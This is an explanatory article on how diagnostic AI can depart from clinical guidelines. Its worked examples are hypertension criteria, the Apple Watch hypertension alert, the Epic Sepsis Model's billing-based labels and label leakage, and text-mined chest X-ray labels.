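# Keeping diagnostic AI in line with clinical criteria: training data, scope, audit and human review

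## What it means for a diagnostic system to depart from clinical criteria

Diagnostic artificial intelligence is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a typed account of symptoms, and returns a judgement about which disease the patient has or may have. Some systems do one job, such as raising an alert when a hospital patient seems to have sepsis. Others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in text, and people can ask them almost any medical question.

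Doctors diagnose and treat many common conditions using rules published by expert bodies. These rules set out which findings must be present, which tests to do and which treatment to offer. An AI system can depart from these rules and still score very well on the test its developer chose.

### The yardsticks, with high blood pressure as the example

Diagnostic criteria are the findings that must be present for a patient to count as having a condition. High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a convenient example because two numbers define it, the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. In the United States, a patient meets the criteria with an average of at least 130 systolic or at least 80 diastolic. HealthDay's *New blood pressure guidelines highlight lifestyle changes, tailored treatment* recounts that the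 American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold from 140/90 in 2017. Someone who averaged 134/84 that year therefore came to meet the criteria because the threshold changed, even if their blood pressure had not.

Not every disease has such a line. Antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, has no standardised diagnostic criteria, according to *Unresolved issues in the diagnosis and management of thrombotic antiphospholipid syndrome*. Doctors often diagnose it with the classification criteria, which experts wrote to select uniform groups of patients for research. The newest version is meant to exclude people who do not have the disease, but its definition is narrower as a result. A developer who labels training cases by those criteria adopts that trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

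A clinical practice guideline covers more than the definition of a condition. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* defines guidelines as statements with recommendations for patient care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The current US guideline on blood pressure, AHA (2025), has one chapter on the definition and another on evaluation and diagnosis, with separate parts on accurate measurement in the clinic and monitoring outside it. A patient can therefore meet the definition without having been diagnosed in the recommended way.

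Many guideline panels rate their recommendations using a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). As described in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, panels rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and the recommendation as strong or conditional (some panels write "weak"). According to Guyatt (2025) in *Core GRADE 7*, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones, and in general only when the certainty is high or moderate. When the certainty is low, the recommendation will be conditional in all but special circumstances.

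The difference between strong and conditional recommendations affects how an auditor should score a diagnostic system. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant dysfunction states that all or almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, whereas a substantial number would decline a conditional one. In a similar table, *A literature review and best practice advice for second and third trimester* pre-eclampsia care treats adherence to a strong recommendation as a possible measure of quality. An auditor therefore has good grounds for counting a departure from a strong recommendation against a system, but doing the same for conditional recommendations would penalise choices that the panel deliberately left open. The auditor also has to check which grading scheme is in use, because the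 AHA has its own classes of recommendation and levels of evidence, while the World Health Organization's panel used GRADE for *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*.

Three more terms describe the system and its testing, and a feature of the Apple Watch illustrates them. The watch's optical sensor records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat. An algorithm analyzes 30 days of this data and notifies the wearer if it finds signs of hypertension, but it doesn't give a blood pressure reading. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the feature on September 11, 2025, and classified it in its letter as "Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software".

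Evaluators score a diagnostic system against a reference standard, the best available determination of whether the patient has the condition. The watch was scored against readings from an ordinary blood pressure cuff. Trial participants took their blood pressure twice every morning and twice every night for 30 days, according to Japan's device regulator, the PMDA. An average of 130 systolic or 80 diastolic counted as hypertension, according to a summary of the US filing by the consultancy Innolitics.

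A training label is the answer a system learns to reproduce for a training example. Average blood pressure readings from a cuff could serve as labels, but collecting a month of readings from each person takes a lot of effort, and many developers instead use the diagnoses doctors have already entered in health records.

A system's intended use is the stated purpose, patients, users and setting for which a developer designed it or a regulator authorised it. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) limits the feature to people aged 22 or older who are not pregnant and have not previously been diagnosed with hypertension.

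### Five kinds of departure

A system may have learned a target that differs from the clinical criteria, because training pushes it to reproduce its labels even where they conflict with those criteria. The neurologist Rastall, in *AI on AI*, gives the case of a stroke that an emergency doctor mistakes for inner-ear disease. The doctor sends the patient home without an MRI scan, and the record keeps the wrong diagnosis unless the patient returns to the same hospital and somebody notices the connection. A model trained on such records cannot distinguish the missed stroke from a real ear problem. Rastall calls the result a "dataset ceiling effect", meaning that the system can become only as accurate as the care that produced its data. This is probably too strict as a general rule, since random errors partly cancel out over a large data set. It holds best where the errors are all in the same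 direction, as in his example. A label can also be wrong by design, as with a sepsis alert whose training label differed from the clinical definition.

Another system reaches the right diagnosis without the required tests. Suppose it diagnoses hypertension from a single clinic reading of 150/95. It will often be right, but some people's blood pressure rises only in the clinic, and home readings are meant to identify them. An evaluator who scores only the final diagnosis won't detect that the system skipped this step.

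The criteria a system follows can be outdated or come from another country. An LLM learns from text written in many years and countries, and may tell the person with 134/84 that the reading is normal because much of that text predates 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Hypertension Detector Coming Next Week After FDA Nod* (2025) reported that Apple planned to offer its feature in 150 countries and regions, including the European Union, but the trial behind the feature used the US threshold. Where the local guideline keeps the threshold at 140/90, the watch can flag a wearer who has hypertension by the trial's standard but whom a local doctor would not diagnose.

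Systems also answer in cases outside their intended use. A pregnant woman who wears the watch may still get a notification, or be reassured by not getting one, though Apple's reported accuracy does not apply to her. A system should abstain, or decline to answer, when a case is outside its scope. This is simple enough to build into a device that asks about age and pregnancy at set-up, but a chatbot that accepts any question has no obvious point at which to check.

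Lastly, a system can misapply the right criteria. It may cite the 130/80 rule correctly but then clear a patient with a reading of 126/84, because it requires both numbers to be high when the rule requires only one. Better labels or a newer guideline would not fix this error, because it lies in the reasoning.

### Measuring the gap

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 meet the guideline's definition of a disease and 150 carry the training label, perhaps because doctors entered the diagnosis after one abnormal reading. Only 70 patients are in both groups. A model that reproduces the label perfectly would flag exactly the 150 labeled patients.

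| | Meets the guideline definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the label; model flags | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| No label; model does not flag | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A developer who tests this model against the label finds no errors, but testing it against the guideline reveals many. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 820 out of 900, or 91%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 70 out of 150, or 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong, and 30 patients with the condition are missed. Ten times as much data with the same kind of label would not help, because the model already matches that label perfectly.

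A further measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects agreement for chance. Model and guideline agree on 70 + 820 = 890 patients, an observed agreement of 0.89. Two unrelated judges who flagged 10% and 15% of patients would also agree quite often: on a positive with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, and on a negative with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which makes 0.78 in all. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves:

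κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance is useful because a model that never flags anybody would agree with the guideline on 900 of the 1,000 patients, more than the 890 above, but its kappa would be 0.

In the PMDA's published table for the watch, 589 of 1,942 participants had hypertension according to the cuff. The watch notified 243 of them, a sensitivity of 41.3%, counting 15 people with too little data as misses. Of the 1,285 participants without hypertension who had enough data, 1,185 received no notification, a specificity of 92.2%. Both results exceeded the goals set in advance, 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. Of the 343 notifications, 243 (71%) were correct.

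That last percentage depends heavily on how common hypertension is among the people wearing the watch. Nearly a third of the trial's participants had it. If only one wearer in ten did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 37% of notifications would be correct. The watch also missed more than half of the participants with hypertension, so the absence of a notification is weak evidence that a wearer's blood pressure is normal.

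All of these numbers compare one final verdict on each patient with another. Guideline concordance, the share of a system's decisions that agree with the applicable guideline, also covers the steps leading to that verdict. A system can have high accuracy and low concordance, or the reverse. In *Initiative to Improve Evidence-Based Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Hospitalist Care*, researchers gave hospital doctors simulated patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. The doctors recognised a flare-up of the disease in 92.4% of cases. But under GOLD, the international criteria that guide COPD treatment, they assigned the correct grade in only 61.9% of cases and the correct patient group in 49.5%.

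A doctor or a system can also order every recommended test and still reach the wrong diagnosis, because tests can be wrong. A bad outcome does not prove that a step was wrong either. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* points out that, for an individual patient, it may become clear only from the results whether a decision to test was inappropriate, and in many cases it never becomes clear. An evaluation of both adherence to clinical criteria and diagnostic accuracy has to measure them separately.

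### How often doctors themselves depart from guidelines

Doctors' practice is a less reliable standard than one might expect. In *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare*, Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook (2020) estimate that about 60% of care follows guidelines, based on large studies of adults and children in the United States, England and Australia. They report that this figure has hardly changed in three decades.

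Average adherence to guidelines can conceal large differences between stages of care and between settings. *Appropriate management of acute gastroenteritis in Australian children* reported 96.1% adherence to guideline indicators for treatment but only 45.5% for diagnosis. On the diagnostic indicators, general practitioners reached 38.5% and emergency departments 85.7%. A model trained on general practice records would therefore learn from a very different standard of work-up than one trained on emergency records, even for the same illness.

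Some departures from clinical criteria are errors. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* examined drug treatment for diabetes and heart disease and found that about a sixth of the quality indicators went unmet. The physicians' most frequent reason was a false belief that the patient did not need the drug. Other departures are intentional. When the same study allowed for valid reasons not to follow the guideline, adherence was higher than earlier studies had suggested. Others may exist only in the records. In *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, a study of suspected child abuse, the records almost never contained the recommended risk assessment, although all 49 professionals who answered a survey said they carried it out. Either they did not write it down or they gave the answer they thought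 proper.

The 40% figure for care that does not agree with guidelines probably overstates how often doctors go wrong, and it is not a rate of misdiagnosis. Still, a system trained on routine care may learn to depart from guidelines, and performing as well as doctors does not prove that a system follows them.

### Whether guidelines should be the standard

Guidelines are useful because they make decisions checkable. Each recommendation is written down before the patient arrives, with a rating of the evidence behind it, so two reviewers can independently apply it to the same record. Without a guideline, reviewers can only weigh one expert's opinion against another's when they disagree about an AI system's advice.

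Critics reply that the standard is often out of date. Braithwaite and colleagues cite an estimate that new research makes around 7% of best practice obsolete every year. If that rate held steady and compounded, about 30% of what a system had learned would be out of date five years after its release, unless it was updated. Guidelines can also lag behind the evidence, and a model that had learned from newer research would then be marked down for a correct answer. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management*, a paper on surgical wound infections, reports that doctors and nurses said they knowingly set aside hospital guidelines that were outdated or lacked detail.

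Guidelines also conflict. The *Systematic review of the appropriateness of eye care delivery* includes a study of glaucoma care in which the frequency of visual field tests complied with the European guideline in 0% of cases and with the British one in 87%. Guidelines can conflict even within one country. In *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders*, about 16% of prescriptions broke the local guidelines but satisfied the national ones. A concordance score can therefore be interpreted only if the evaluator has said which guideline applies and why.

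The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns patients with several diseases. Panels mostly write about one condition at a time, and *Physician clinical management strategies and reasoning* lists poor fit with multiple illnesses among the known reasons physicians do not adhere. Circumstances outside medicine also matter. Meera Kataria Atkins, a physician executive quoted from a panel discussion in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue*, gave the example of a recommended therapy that the patient cannot get. A system that recommends it anyway follows the criteria fully but does not help the patient.

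The usual approach is to follow the guideline by default and accept a departure when someone has recorded the reason and others can review it. There is decent evidence that this works among doctors. *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (Global Family Doctor, 2010) summarises a US study by Stephen Persell and colleagues. Physicians could enter a medical reason for departing from any of 16 quality measures, and a panel of peers judged the entries. In seven months the physicians recorded 650 exceptions, 36 of them without a medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and the rest uncertain.

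Each review took under five minutes, but it took 65 reviews to produce one change in care, which could mean more than five hours of a reviewer's time. Physicians changed 8 of the 19 decisions that drew critical feedback. They had no money at stake, and the researchers warned that financial incentives might alter the findings.

This answer only partly applies to AI. A physician who records "allergic to this drug" is reporting on a patient they have seen. An LLM can produce a plausible reason for almost any departure, so a reviewer has to check the reason against the patient's record. With that check, a workable rule is to count an unexplained departure from a strong recommendation as a fault and to send an explained one to a person who can judge it.

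Four remedies address these departures. Developers can choose and label training data carefully so that the model is trained to match the clinical definition rather than a convenient stand-in. Developers and regulators can limit a system to a stated use and have it abstain on everything else. Hospitals or outside evaluators can audit its decisions against guidelines, including the tests it orders or omits before the diagnosis. Clinicians can review its output before anyone acts on it, provided they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

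## Sepsis prediction: a training label that differed from the clinical definition

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a racing pulse, have many other causes. Hospitals therefore want software that warns them of sepsis early. The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems.

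The model gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version, which Epic released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, including antibiotics. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic released a revised version in 2022, but the poor results that researchers published in 2021 and 2024 concern the first version and show what Epic had to fix.

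### How Epic built the original label

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic labeled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

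Both facts were already in the records, so the label took little work to create. But hospitals and departments bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably have no billing code, so the model would have been trained to treat that patient as not having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, said that Epic had in effect built it to find the cases that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed them.

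*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Epic's explanation that the current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when the company developed the first model. Experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, so this is a fair point about the training data but a weaker defence of a product released two years later.

### One patient under three definitions

Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Researchers infer the suspicion from what clinicians did, because a computer cannot look it up directly. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, required a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. They also required a rise of at least two points in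 the SOFA score, which grades the severity of organ dysfunction, between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

Medicare, the US federal insurer for older people, uses the SEP-1 measure to judge how well hospitals treat sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) applied the SEP-1 definition of sepsis by looking for two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. They set the onset of sepsis at the time when both the inflammation and organ dysfunction criteria had been met.

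A hypothetical woman is in hospital with pneumonia. At 8:00 her temperature is 38.6 °C and her pulse is 112. At 9:00 her doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and a nurse gives the first dose at 9:30. At noon the laboratory reports that her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen from 0.9 to 2.3 mg/dL. The nurse gives a second dose of antibiotics that evening.

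| | Original Epic label | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1, as computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes her a case | A billing code for sepsis | Culture, antibiotics and a two-point rise in SOFA | Fever, fast pulse and high creatinine |
| When sepsis begins | 9:00 | 9:00 or noon, depending on the study | Noon |
| If the hospital bills only for pneumonia | Not a case | Still a case | Still a case |
| If no clinician suspects infection | Not a case | Not a case | Still a case |

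Sepsis-3 allows two possible onset times because studies date onset differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) dated it from the culture or the antibiotics, whereas Wong, Currey and colleagues dated it from when the patient met the criteria.

The table's last row shows a weakness of Sepsis-3 as a training label. The label no longer depends on billing, but a computer can find a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. SEP-1 as computed here does not have that problem, though computed versions differ in detail from the official measure.

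The choice of definition also changes how much sepsis a hospital appears to have. In the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under SEP-1. A third definition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, gave 3,881.

### The Michigan validation of 2021

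In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they met the CDC's surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. In total, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) met this definition.

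Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of false alarms at every possible alert threshold, but the area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. Then:

AUROC = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 3, and two without it score 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

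At Michigan the model reached 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The hospital used an alert threshold of 6. At that score the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and 843 of them involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to assess eight people to find one with sepsis. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that the tool kept flagging a man with a rapidly worsening lung disease because he was short of breath and had a fast pulse. The clinician said that warnings appeared two or three times a day and that nurses worried they were failing him.

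The first version's results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* tools found that outside tests generally gave lower and more variable results than Epic's own tests. TechTarget reported that the review's pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

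The argument about the threshold is not convincing. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have changed their care. But the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each of them. A hospital might accept that ratio for such a deadly disease if each check took a minute or two, but not if it meant blood tests and precautionary antibiotics.

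Singh said that his side and Epic differed over what sepsis was and when it began. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

### Label leakage

The timing of a score matters because a doctor's suspicion of sepsis changes what is in the patient's record. At 9:00 the doctor of the woman with pneumonia orders a culture and antibiotics. The antibiotics enter her record and are among the model's inputs, so her next score might jump from 4 to 8 and set off an alert. At noon she meets the SEP-1 criteria. An evaluator who counts every score before noon will credit the model with a correct warning more than two hours early, although the doctor had acted before the alert.

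This is label leakage, in which the input contains information that exists only because clinicians already suspected or knew the diagnosis. It makes a model look accurate in testing even though the model is of little use at the bedside.

In 2024 Kamran and colleagues measured how much the first version's accuracy fell when they excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. That period includes the one in the 2021 study, so their work is a closer look at the same hospital rather than an independent replication. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

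| Scores that the researchers counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores that also came before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the last result to a coin toss. When the researchers looked at one type of order at a time, the AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when they used scores from before the blood culture, and barely changed when they used scores from before fluids. A blood culture is a strong sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with leakage.

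Leakage does not explain the whole fall, because early in a stay the record holds less data for any model to use. To check this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15 and the simple one by 0.09, so the effect of leakage is probably closer to the difference of 0.06. The method may also have lowered both models' results, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients who never had one of these orders had their whole stay to reach a high one. Even so, the first version showed no ability to identify patients before their doctors did, which was what hospitals wanted it for.

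Diagnostic codes can leak even more information about the outcome. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital using only the codes for the same admission. They used data on 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. All three models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that also had many other inputs. The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

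Staff finalise these codes only after discharge. In the paper's example, a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. A model in use on the first day would have only "abdominal pain", but the database records all of these events under the admission. A superficial injury to the cornea was also among one model's most useful codes, perhaps because doctors record one only when the patient has nothing more serious.

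A model that relies on leaked antibiotic orders performs about as well in use as it did in testing, because the orders are already in the record when it runs, but its predictions come too late to help. Discharge codes are not yet in the record at that point, so a model that relies on them cannot match its test accuracy in use. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within the same admission, and 37 of them (40%) used such codes even though the database's documentation warns against it. They picked frequently cited studies, so the rate for the whole field may differ, and some codes, such as one for long-standing diabetes, would have been known at admission anyway. Still, the mistake is clearly not limited to beginners, and reviewers do not reliably catch it.

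### The repair

One way to repair such a model is to take its training label from the clinical definition. Epic did this in 2022, when it trained its revised version on the Sepsis-3 definition.

Someone then has to check the computed label against patients' charts, because a formula applied to a database can make errors that only someone reading the charts would notice. Dutta and colleagues checked only 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew them from all encounters, of which 2.9% met Sepsis-3, they would expect about one case of sepsis. A better check would use a few hundred charts, half with the label and half without. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study, Sepsis-3 computed from records agrees only imperfectly with physicians' chart reviews.

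Preventing leakage requires a time cut-off that excludes everything recorded after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues urge developers to consider this during training, because a model trained on data from after treatment will learn to rely on those data. In their 2026 study, Wong, Currey and colleagues credit the revised version with addressing earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as an input. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the revised version's inputs. Hospitals therefore need to apply the cut-off when they test the model, whatever the developer did.

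The last fix is to retrain the model on each hospital's own patients. The first version used the same weights at every hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that this version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Mass General Brigham trained the revised version on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

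### Whether the revised model works better

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the largest test so far, ran both versions on the same patients in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The revised version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the revised version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

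The researchers then repeated the test that the first version had failed, counting only scores from before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the revised version does not depend on doctors' suspicions the way the first did. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

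Clinicians saw these alerts, however, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders then help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians, and found an AUROC of 0.89 against Sepsis-3.

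The researchers' check for leakage is not very informative. They report no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so there was little left to remove. When they instead counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Leakage may explain part of the drop, and part may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis.

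Comparing the Massachusetts study's AUROC of 0.89 with the 0.63 from the 2021 Michigan study would exaggerate the improvement. The Michigan study covered hospitalised patients, while 68% of the encounters in the Massachusetts study were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to rank as low risk. Among the Massachusetts patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

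Comparing both versions on the same patients is fairer, but it can't show how much the new label contributed. Epic replaced the regression with an ensemble of decision trees at the same time, and all four health systems tuned the model to their own data. The revised version also had an advantage because the researchers scored it against Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. The Massachusetts results ease this concern somewhat, since the model ranked patients even better under SEP-1, which it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.94.

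False alarms remain the main weakness. In the Massachusetts study, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct. No threshold brought the positive predictive value above 50%. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

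The headline sensitivity also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

Sepsis-3 itself may be an awkward target for a warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025) reports this divergence from a survey of 153 clinicians. If doctors would want to treat a patient before the official onset, a model can give a warning before that onset and still be too late.

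Nobody has yet shown that the revised version saves lives. The evidence for the first version was mixed. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which the tool's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, while Kamran and colleagues cite another that found no change in the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. However, that study identified patients from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the count.

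The revised version did better than the original at all four health systems, so hospitals using the original have good reason to switch. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

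## X-ray detectors: wrong cues in the training images and an audit that looked for them

Developers of chest X-ray detectors needed labels for hundreds of thousands of images. Like Epic with its billing codes, they used a record that ordinary care already produces, the radiologist's report on each X-ray.

### Labels mined from reports

Dozens of research teams have published results on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team built the first version. Labeling X-rays takes medical training, so the team wrote software to extract labels from the radiology reports. The software looked for eight common findings, including pneumonia and pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around the lung, which can make the lung collapse).

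Negation was the difficult part. If a report describes the lungs as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple search for "clear of" may cancel only the first disease and leave the other two as positive labels. The team's software therefore analysed the grammar of each sentence, so that "clear of" cancelled all three. If a report named no disease, the software labelled the image normal. The later version of the dataset has 14 findings and 112,120 images of 30,805 patients.

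Wang and colleagues tested the software on reports from another collection, for which people had already noted the main findings. About 90% of its labels were correct, and it picked up 91% of the findings. But this test compared text with text, so it did not measure whether the labels matched the images.

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) later made that comparison in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, judging whether the finding was visible in 50 images for each label. The review used a lenient standard, which accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding, and a stricter one closer to normal practice.

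| Label | Correct in the text test | Visible, lenient standard | Visible, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | Not tested | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

Oakden-Rayner's main explanation is that radiologists write for a colleague who knows the patient, so they leave out much of what they see. For example, a report may say only "no change compared to previous", which helps the colleague but is useless for text mining. This explains well why some images labelled "normal" showed abnormalities, but not why so many labelled findings were invisible. Some of those labels probably drew on information outside the image, such as a fever. Other findings may have been visible only in the original images, because the public copies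 have 255 shades of grey instead of several thousand, and the heart often appears in them as a plain white shape that hides whatever is behind it.

Newer collections seem to have similar problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two widely used collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which used the same automated labeller. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They changed many "lung cancer" labels to no finding, infection or fluid. On about a fifth of the images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. The paper attributes these disagreements to poor image quality, but radiologists also disagree about good images. With only two readers and 240 images, the study is better evidence that the labels are unreliable than of their exact error rate.

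### A wrong label and a label with another meaning

Emphysema is a lung disease in which the air sacs break down. But 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" in Oakden-Rayner's sample showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. These labels are wrong, and anyone competent to read the images can correct them by re-reading them.

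Pneumothorax is a different case. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In 80% of the pneumothorax images, a drain was already in place, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. These patients did have a pneumothorax in the sense that matters to the ward team, so the labels were true. But a developer who wants to detect untreated pneumothorax needs a label for visible air around the lung, and re-reading the images will help only if the readers apply that definition.

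The "pneumonia" label has the same weakness. *CheXpert* (2019) acknowledges that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, but uses the label for images that suggest an infection. A model trained on these labels learns what looks like pneumonia to a radiologist, while a doctor's diagnosis also rests on symptoms and tests.

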